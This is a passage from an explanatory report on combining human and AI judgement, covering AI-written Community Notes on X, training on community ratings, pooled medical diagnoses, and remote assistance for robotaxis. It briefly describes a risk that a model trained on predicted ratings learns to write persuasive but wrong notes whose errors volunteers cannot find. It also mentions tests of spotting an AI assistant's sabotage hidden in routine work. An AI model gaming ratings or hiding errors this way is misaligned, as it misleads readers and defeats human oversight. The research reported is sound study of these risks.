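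A few operators now produce many of the notes that readers see. The news site Indicator counted eight AI contributors that wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta found that X runs the six that dominate. Raters can reject any note these systems write, but they can't approve a note that nobody has proposed, so a topic that X's software consistently passes over will get fewer corrections unless people or other developers' systems write notes about it.

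### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues, who included members of X's team, proposed in 2025 that the ratings should also train the models that write the notes. They called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would adapt RLHF to the ratings of a whole community, in three steps:

1. Developers train a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note.
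2. From these predicted ratings, they calculate the score that the bridging formula would give it.
3. They use that score as the reward when training the language model.

In the earlier example, a reward based on the plain average of the ten ratings would teach a model to write notes like Y, while one based on the bridging score would favour notes like X.

Li and colleagues describe four risks. The first is that a model learns to write persuasive but wrong notes. The bridging score would filter out errors that only one camp believes, but not errors that neither camp notices. A stronger model could also collect impressive evidence for almost any claim, making its mistakes harder for volunteers to find.

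Li and colleagues' second worry is that a model that only maximises the predicted score would settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach, though this would sometimes mean rewarding a note with a lower predicted score.

The other two risks concern the volunteers. AI writers could produce more notes than people can rate, and people might stop writing if machines do most of it. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street, offers some evidence on both risks from September 2025 to March 2026. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note that X published, while human notes needed 908. AI writers also hadn't visibly driven people away. People still wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month as AI output grew from 93 notes to more than 8,000. But the study ends before the period in which eight AI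 contributors wrote half of the visible notes. Indicator also reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote notes each month in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025, starting before AI writers arrived in any number.

X has trained at least one model on the community's feedback. CN Grok, one of the two versions of Grok in the Community Writer, had extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that this training used information about what people had found helpful, so that the model would write notes people find helpful, which is also the aim of the 2025 proposal. They don't specify the training algorithm or the reward, so it's unclear whether X used reinforcement learning or simulated the ratings of different kinds of users. It's also unclear how much the training helped, because the Community Writer's results depend on the filters and the deletion of weak notes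 as well.

A model can also learn from earlier notes without any change to its parameters. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built EvoNote, a system that writes notes on health posts. An AI judge reviews each note, and the system then stores a lesson, such as checking the original source of a statistic, to use when it handles a similar post. Another AI judge preferred EvoNote's notes to human ones in 89.6% of cases. That judge compared notes on the same four qualities that had guided the lessons, including clarity and trustworthiness, so EvoNote had already been adapted to the test's criteria. The test did not require X's raters to approve the notes.

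### The field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

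| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and published | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Most notes in both groups never received a verdict. Human notes were more likely to be published, but they also tended to come earlier, because X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the penalty is smaller for notes with more ratings. A note that scored 0.5 before the penalty would drop to 0.35 with 22 ratings and fail, but only to 0.43 with 51 ratings, which could be enough to pass.

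Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters did much the same, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker treated politics as a continuous scale, the advantage of AI notes disappeared at a viewpoint of about 0.55, and raters further to the right scored human notes higher. The exact point depends on the simple curve they fitted. They conclude that AI notes got more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of the three groups' averages, but the advantage came overwhelmingly from neutral and left-leaning raters.

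The choice of sources may partly explain this. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and rarely linked to posts on X, while 18.7% of human notes did. Surveys have found that Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to think fact-checkers are biased, and some may feel the same about mainstream news agencies.

To reduce the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. When the same person had rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases. These differences are small, and the comparison wasn't blind, since raters could see which notes an AI system had written. They may also have learned something from one note before rating the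 other.

Raters who explained their views praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and neutral language. They also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (37%, compared with 26% for human notes), in many cases because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Raters who criticized a note called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a human had written it, but these are the raters' opinions, not fact-checks.

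R Street found the opposite order for publication, with 18.0% of AI notes published and 8.9% of human ones. Its human notes covered all of X, including many posts for which nobody had requested a note. In nearly 18% of the human notes, the writer had classified the post as not misleading, an option that AI writers don't have. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence about writing quality because both kinds of note were about the same posts, while R Street's figures are better evidence of how often each kind reaches readers.

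### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, in which people help revise an AI draft. An experienced note writer flags a post, and Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system then decides whether to write a new version, and volunteers rate that one too. Unlike rating alone, suggestions let people tell the model what is wrong.

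De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 5, on 10,600 posts. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first. Notes with seven or more versions improved most, though many got worse at some point.

About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly 5% objected to the use of AI. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing that could be checked. The system adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. In the 285 revisions that De and colleagues could score before and after, challenges to the main claim were associated with larger improvements, and suggestions from politically extreme raters with smaller ones.

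Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Counting by post instead of by version could raise the collaborative rate to at most about 3%, because there were fewer than two versions per post.

De and colleagues identify limited human participation as a key bottleneck. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, even counting people across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note needs at least five ratings to get a score, and the penalty makes publication almost impossible with so few. Revision makes the shortage worse, because each version needs new ratings. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second, and 22% rated the fifth. The volunteers who took part were more politically polarised than raters of other notes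 and more active, averaging 936 ratings each compared with 252.

A shortage of raters may not be the only reason for the low success rate. More than three quarters of the posts had received no other kind of note, so some may have been harder to correct or not worth correcting. De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings forward to later versions, using people who rated two versions to estimate how the others would have changed their minds. They also suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes and making it clearer that people can rate without writing a suggestion.

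### Choosing rules and drafting statements as a group

Community Notes raters judge one text at a time. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose general rules for a language model instead. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with broad support in each of the opinion groups Polis found, which is also a form of bridging. They turned these into the written principles for a model trained with Constitutional AI, and the project became known as Collective Constitutional AI.

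About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. A model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. Participants never rated answers during training, so their influence depended on how the researchers edited their statements and how the AI judge applied them. In August 2025, OpenAI published a related exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged model answers. OpenAI compared their preferences with its written rules for its models and changed some rules where they differed, though, as in Anthropic's project, the company made the final decisions.

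Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement for a small group that disagrees about a political question. Each member first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised statement in the same way. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were other participants, not professionals. Group members also tended to agree more after the process. Results were similar in a representative sample of about 200 people. The system doesn't check whether the opinions it combines are factually correct,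 so a group can endorse a shared mistake.

Michiel Bakker, one of the designers of the Habermas Machine, went on to work on Community Notes and co-wrote the 2025 proposal to train models on community feedback. Like the Habermas Machine, the proposed reward model predicts how different people would react to a text before anyone reads it. In the Habermas Machine, the people whose reactions it predicts then read and criticise the result. Under the 2025 proposal, volunteers would still rate the finished notes, but most of the drafts used to train the model would go only to simulated raters.

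## Doctors and AI models as voters on one diagnosis

A medical case usually has a correct diagnosis, whereas Community Notes has no answer key and its raters can only say whether they find a note helpful. Researchers can therefore use medical cases to measure whether people and AI models are right more often together than apart. They call it complementarity when the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone.

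Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested whether doctors and language models complement each other in diagnosing 2,133 written cases. They combined 40,762 answers from doctors with those of five language models. Mixed groups of doctors and models diagnosed the cases more accurately than doctors or models did, whether alone or in groups of their own kind.

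The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on short descriptions of patients. About 3,700 doctors contributed, most of them still in training. Each gave one diagnosis or a ranked list before seeing the correct answer, which the case's author had supplied and an expert panel had checked. The models read the same text and listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. The doctors and models never conferred, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards by combining their lists.

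### Turning lists into votes

Two doctors may write "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" and mean the same thing. A program therefore matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical terms and their synonyms. Comparing the words was enough to match 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a model trained on medical text picked the entry closest in meaning. Where both methods could be used, they chose the same entry 99.4% of the time.

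Each diagnosis then got 1 point for every list that ranked it first, 1/2 for every list that ranked it second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Suppose a doctor lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. One model lists pneumonia first and the clot second, and another lists asthma first and the clot second. The clot gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1.5 and asthma gets 1. The group's answer is the clot, although only the doctor ranked it first.

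The program also multiplied each voter's points by a weight, as in the weighted votes of crowd workers. It learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the others. Each voter's weight started at 1 and, whenever the voter got a case right, rose by the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of four, a voter gained 0.75 for being the only one who was right and nothing if everyone was right. All doctors shared one weight, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. With equal weights, mixed groups still generally beat individual doctors and models.

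### How the groups compared

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the five models combined beat 85% of the doctors on the cases those doctors had solved. Even so, adding one doctor improved every model. Adding a model also improved groups of doctors, and the best two models helped them more than another doctor did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little.

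The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was missing from a list of five.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 49% |
| One model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five doctors combined | 22% |
| Best model and one doctor, both missing it | about 24% |
| Best model and five doctors, both missing it | about 15% |

The last two rows are based on how often doctors named the correct diagnosis when the best model missed it. One doctor did so in about 30% of those cases, and five doctors did in about 55%. The rows show the lowest miss rates the mixed groups could have achieved. The actual rates could be higher, because a correct diagnosis that only one member listed can drop out of the combined top five.

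If the best model and a doctor had made unrelated mistakes, both would have missed the diagnosis in 17% of cases (34% × 49%). Both actually missed it in 24%, which means that some cases were hard for both, but each still correctly diagnosed many cases that the other missed. The models' answers matched one another more often than they matched doctors' answers, especially when both answers were wrong.

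The large number of possible answers also helped. On a yes-or-no question, two voters who are both wrong must give the same answer. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so voters who are wrong tend to give different diagnoses, while correct diagnoses get points from several lists.

Zöller and colleagues expect the gains to be smaller in a real clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones and the very hardest, and doctors in a clinic seldom have to work from a finished text. The study also didn't cover treatment, so it can't show how many patients would have done better. Two of the study's authors co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

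The models are also old: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), appeared in June 2024, and the models' makers have since released several generations of better ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a newer medical system, Doctorina, with eight primary care doctors. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right more often than each doctor's, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Each comparison covered only about 30 cases, so the size of the lead is uncertain. A lead near the top of that range would leave doctors far fewer mistakes to correct than the models of 2024 did.

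### When two judges make the same mistakes

Error correlation measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor is right 70% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 6% of cases, and the doctor is right in the other 14% where the AI is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 15% of cases, and the doctor can correct the AI in only 5%. The doctor is equally accurate in both examples but contributes much less to the group in the second.

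By this measure, a second language model often adds little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini answer 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. If that trend has continued, newer models will be more accurate but less useful as checks on each other.

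Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote got only 84.3%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

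### A second person only when needed

Zöller and colleagues' method needs past results to set its weights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous:

1. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also independently.

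Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the AI and the first person are both right in 56 and both wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, and the second person gets 70% of those right, or 26.6. The tree is therefore right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree uses 1.38 people per case on average, while the majority vote uses 2.42, even if it calls the third person only when the first two disagree.

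If people are right 60% of the time, the AI and the first person are both right in 48 of 100 cases and disagree in 44. The second person decides those 44 and gets an average of 26.4 right, fewer than the 32 the AI got right. The tree is therefore right 74.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. With this AI, the tree is as accurate as the AI alone when people are right two thirds of the time. If people are right more than 80% of the time, three of them voting are more accurate than the tree.

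These results depend on errors being independent. If people err wherever the AI errs, the first person confirms each of the AI's mistakes, the second is never asked, and the tree can't do better than the AI's own 80%. People who are right 70% of the time would also make mistakes in some cases the AI gets right. If those mistakes fell at random among those cases, they would lower the result to about 79%.

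Berger and colleagues replayed the tree on six existing sets of decisions, which covered skin cancer, faked videos, world events and whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat groups of 15 people, but in all six sets it was less accurate than the AI alone. Because of the gap in accuracy between people and AI, and the errors they shared, every set fell outside the range in which the tree can beat both the people and the AI.

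The tree may still be useful where a person has to approve each decision, since at least one person always agrees with the result. It also lets a hospital choose which mistakes to avoid. If the AI calls a mole cancerous on slight evidence, the tree misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people for tests. If the AI calls every mole cancerous, the tree reports cancer whenever either person does.

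### Independent answers or AI advice

More commonly, a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the decision. This takes only one person, but they must recognise when the AI is wrong, and relying on its advice may weaken their skills over time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during a colonoscopy and spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

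The difference came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. They disagreed on about 34 of 100 typical cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those.

| | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | accepts 34% | rejects 80% | about 17 or 18 |
| Second person in the tree | agrees with AI in 71% | disagrees with AI in 47% | about 21 |

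People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. Always choosing the AI's answer would also have settled 21 of the 34 correctly. By these averages, the tree did better than advice because it made more use of the AI's answers, and its second person added almost nothing to what the AI could do alone.

At the same acceptance rates, a person in the earlier example who would be right 70% of the time alone would reach about 75% with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. To match the tree's 82.6%, they would have to accept 64% of the AI's correct advice instead of 34%, without accepting any more of its wrong advice.

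Explaining the advice didn't reliably solve the problem. In 16 comparisons where the AI also gave an explanation, the tree did better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A second person who is nearly guessing makes a poor tiebreaker, and in that situation people would do best to accept most of the AI's advice.

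The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree called in a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second role to senior experts, who would see only the contested cases. When someone from the least accurate third of participants had a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, the tree beat advice by 17 points. When the tiebreaker also came from the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than advice. The researchers built these pairs from old data, so nobody has yet shown how the tree would work in a busy clinic.

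AI advice can help doctors most with the diseases they know least about. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors gained most on diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, though they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who saw the same AI advice during a cancer diagnosis task shared fewer mistakes than people without help. They scored 26 on a measure of shared errors, compared with 47 for the others, and they gained more from a majority vote. The AI may have removed the mistakes that most people make on the same cases, leaving more individual ones. Independent answers are therefore valuable only if they are good enough.

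### What older trials found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such trials, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

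The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

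In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore much better evidence about advice than about pooling independent answers. They also depend on the baseline. A hospital that must have a doctor make the decision may care most about the gain of 0.64, while one that could let the AI decide should look at the loss of 0.23. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a later review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI, but that they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance instead of patients' health.

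The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the summary and found that only 10 had given participants the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range included no gain. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

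### When the AI is far ahead

Vaccaro and colleagues' split suggests that people will add less as AI improves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people from Prolific. The questions covered science, searching for facts, long stories, logic puzzles and spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time.

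The researchers kept the AI's answer when the AI was confident and considered the people's answer when it was not. The best version of this rule was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. It would take a much larger study to distinguish such a gain from chance.

On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy. If their errors had been unrelated, that share would have been about 15%, but many questions were hard for both. The rule actually used achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

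Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One method showed them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People mostly became better at accepting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI had been right and by only 5.3 points where it had been wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

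A second method split each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It did not help detect deception, because the AI split up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

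The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors in science. The AI was also far from the strongest available, so a leading model could leave even less for people to correct.

### Showing raters the evidence

Human raters contributed more in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people and an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%.

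The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Choosing by confidence helped because the AI was less confident when it was likely to be wrong, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the same sentences.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate if the AI was right but less accurate if it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The only kind that clearly helped showed just search results and quotations from the web pages the AI had selected. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, not clearly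 different from 61.5% without help. A useful quotation can support the right conclusion even if the AI drew the wrong one from it.

The whole system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when it used majority votes from raters who saw this evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted answers were collected in an earlier round and the same people could return. A later round makes this more likely, since unassisted individuals had by then improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the mix without AI help reached 90.3%. In that round, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse. Help that suits a beginner can get in the way of someone more experienced, so a developer would need to keep testing it as raters improve.

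### How much a weaker judge can add

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they disagree on 27.5, and the AI is right in 23.75 of those. The doctor can improve the result only if there is a way to identify the other 3.75, where the doctor is right. The confirmation tree can't identify them, so it would send all 27.5 cases to a second doctor and lower accuracy to about 92%.

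Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that under their model of confidence, no rule that uses only the two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge if the correlation between their errors is above a certain level. When the correlation is high, the judges disagree mostly on cases where both are unsure, so confidence is little help in telling who is right. In data on 4,000 pairs of a person and an image-recognition model, combining answers gained 4.2 points on average when the correlation was below that level. When it was above, the gain was 0.3 points, which could be chance.

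Their simplest formula puts the limit at about the judges' own accuracy, but it holds only for two equally good judges who do little better than guessing. It doesn't apply to a doctor and a much stronger AI, where the limit also depends on how well each judge's confidence tracks their accuracy. The proof also leaves out discussion, in which two judges might reach an answer that neither had at first. Looking up new evidence, as Jain and colleagues' raters did, can also change the answers before any rule combines them.

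In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) count corrections, which lets them avoid assumptions about confidence. A combination beats the AI only if it fixes more of the AI's answers than it spoils. In seven clinical datasets, they found that people could become less likely to correct the AI when it was much stronger, which they call a "dominance trap". A better AI leaves fewer mistakes to find, and people may also catch a smaller share of them.

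Besides using the AI's confidence, a system could choose which cases to send to people by the kind of threat involved, even when the AI is sure of its answer. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signals other than confidence, including ones inside the model that might show when it is confidently wrong, but they have not yet tested them.

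## Remote assistants who answer questions from driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars use remote assistance, a service in which a person at a distance answers questions from the vehicle. The car needs an answer within seconds because it may block the road if it waits in traffic, whereas a hospital can let a doubtful scan wait until a second doctor is free. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

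### One request at Waymo

Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, has described its service in some detail. Suppose one of its cars approaches a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses this example, and Waymo's letter of February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey adds more about how the company handles requests. The exchange has five steps:

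1. The driving software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified to answer that type of request.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. They can also rewind the video.
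4. The assistant answers. Some requests need only a fact, such as whether the car is clean. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, for instance through a private driveway to make room for a truck.
5. The software checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it. The assistant returns to a pool, and their next question may come from a different car.

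This takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car's software stays in control throughout. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before the assistant answers. Waymo accepts some wasted questions in return for less delay, as did Bolt, the system that collected crowd workers' answers in advance.

In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The car can also stay where it is if it finds no safe way to follow the advice, and Waymo may then have to send someone to collect it.

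A Waymo assistant can tell the software what an object is but cannot brake, which is almost the reverse of the Uber test driver's position in 2018. Waymo doesn't rely on assistants to avoid collisions, because even a few seconds' wait would be too long.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its assistants can give advice, change a car's path, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, they can drive it remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

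Waymo has a limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Transmission delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. The same delay poses much less risk when someone is telling a stationary car which lane is closed, because the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

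The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. If an assistant's answer determines whether a car moves, the assistant makes part of the driving decision, even though software steers.

### The school bus in Austin

An assistant's answer had that effect in Austin on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

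At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on such a road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then passed the bus.

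A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them with no connection to Waymo in the NTSB's account.

The software had stopped the car in the right place and sent a query to a remote assistant. If the car had waited for the stop arms to fold in, it would have obeyed the law. The query made the outcome worse because the system let one wrong answer override a safe default.

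Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this safeguard works best when the car can detect the problem. For example, its sensors can show that a cyclist is about to enter a proposed path. They are less useful for catching a wrong answer when the car requested help because it could not interpret its sensor data with confidence. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

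A system can reduce this risk by weighing an answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus has active signals at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1, which still leaves a 32% chance that the signals are active. If wrongly passing the bus is much worse than waiting unnecessarily, the car should stay where it is. A second, independent "No" would lower the chance to about 2%, but a second assistant would help less if both assistants misread the same unclear video. The confirmation tree for diagnoses uses a second person similarly. Waymo has not disclosed how its software weighs an assistant's answer.

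Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. Distance doesn't explain the mistake, because the assistant was in the United States rather than at an overseas call centre, and Waymo's typical one-way transmission delay there is 150 milliseconds. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were out before the question and still out after the answer, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. An unusual fault in the connection remains possible.

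The NTSB has not published a finding on the cause, so it is still unknown why the assistant answered "No". Waymo's cars have also passed school buses for reasons that may not involve assistants. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a defect that could make cars stop for a bus and then start again too early. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin incident.

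In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether that update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. School authorities have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no tickets over school buses since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That suggests some improvement, though police don't ticket every violation.

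### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

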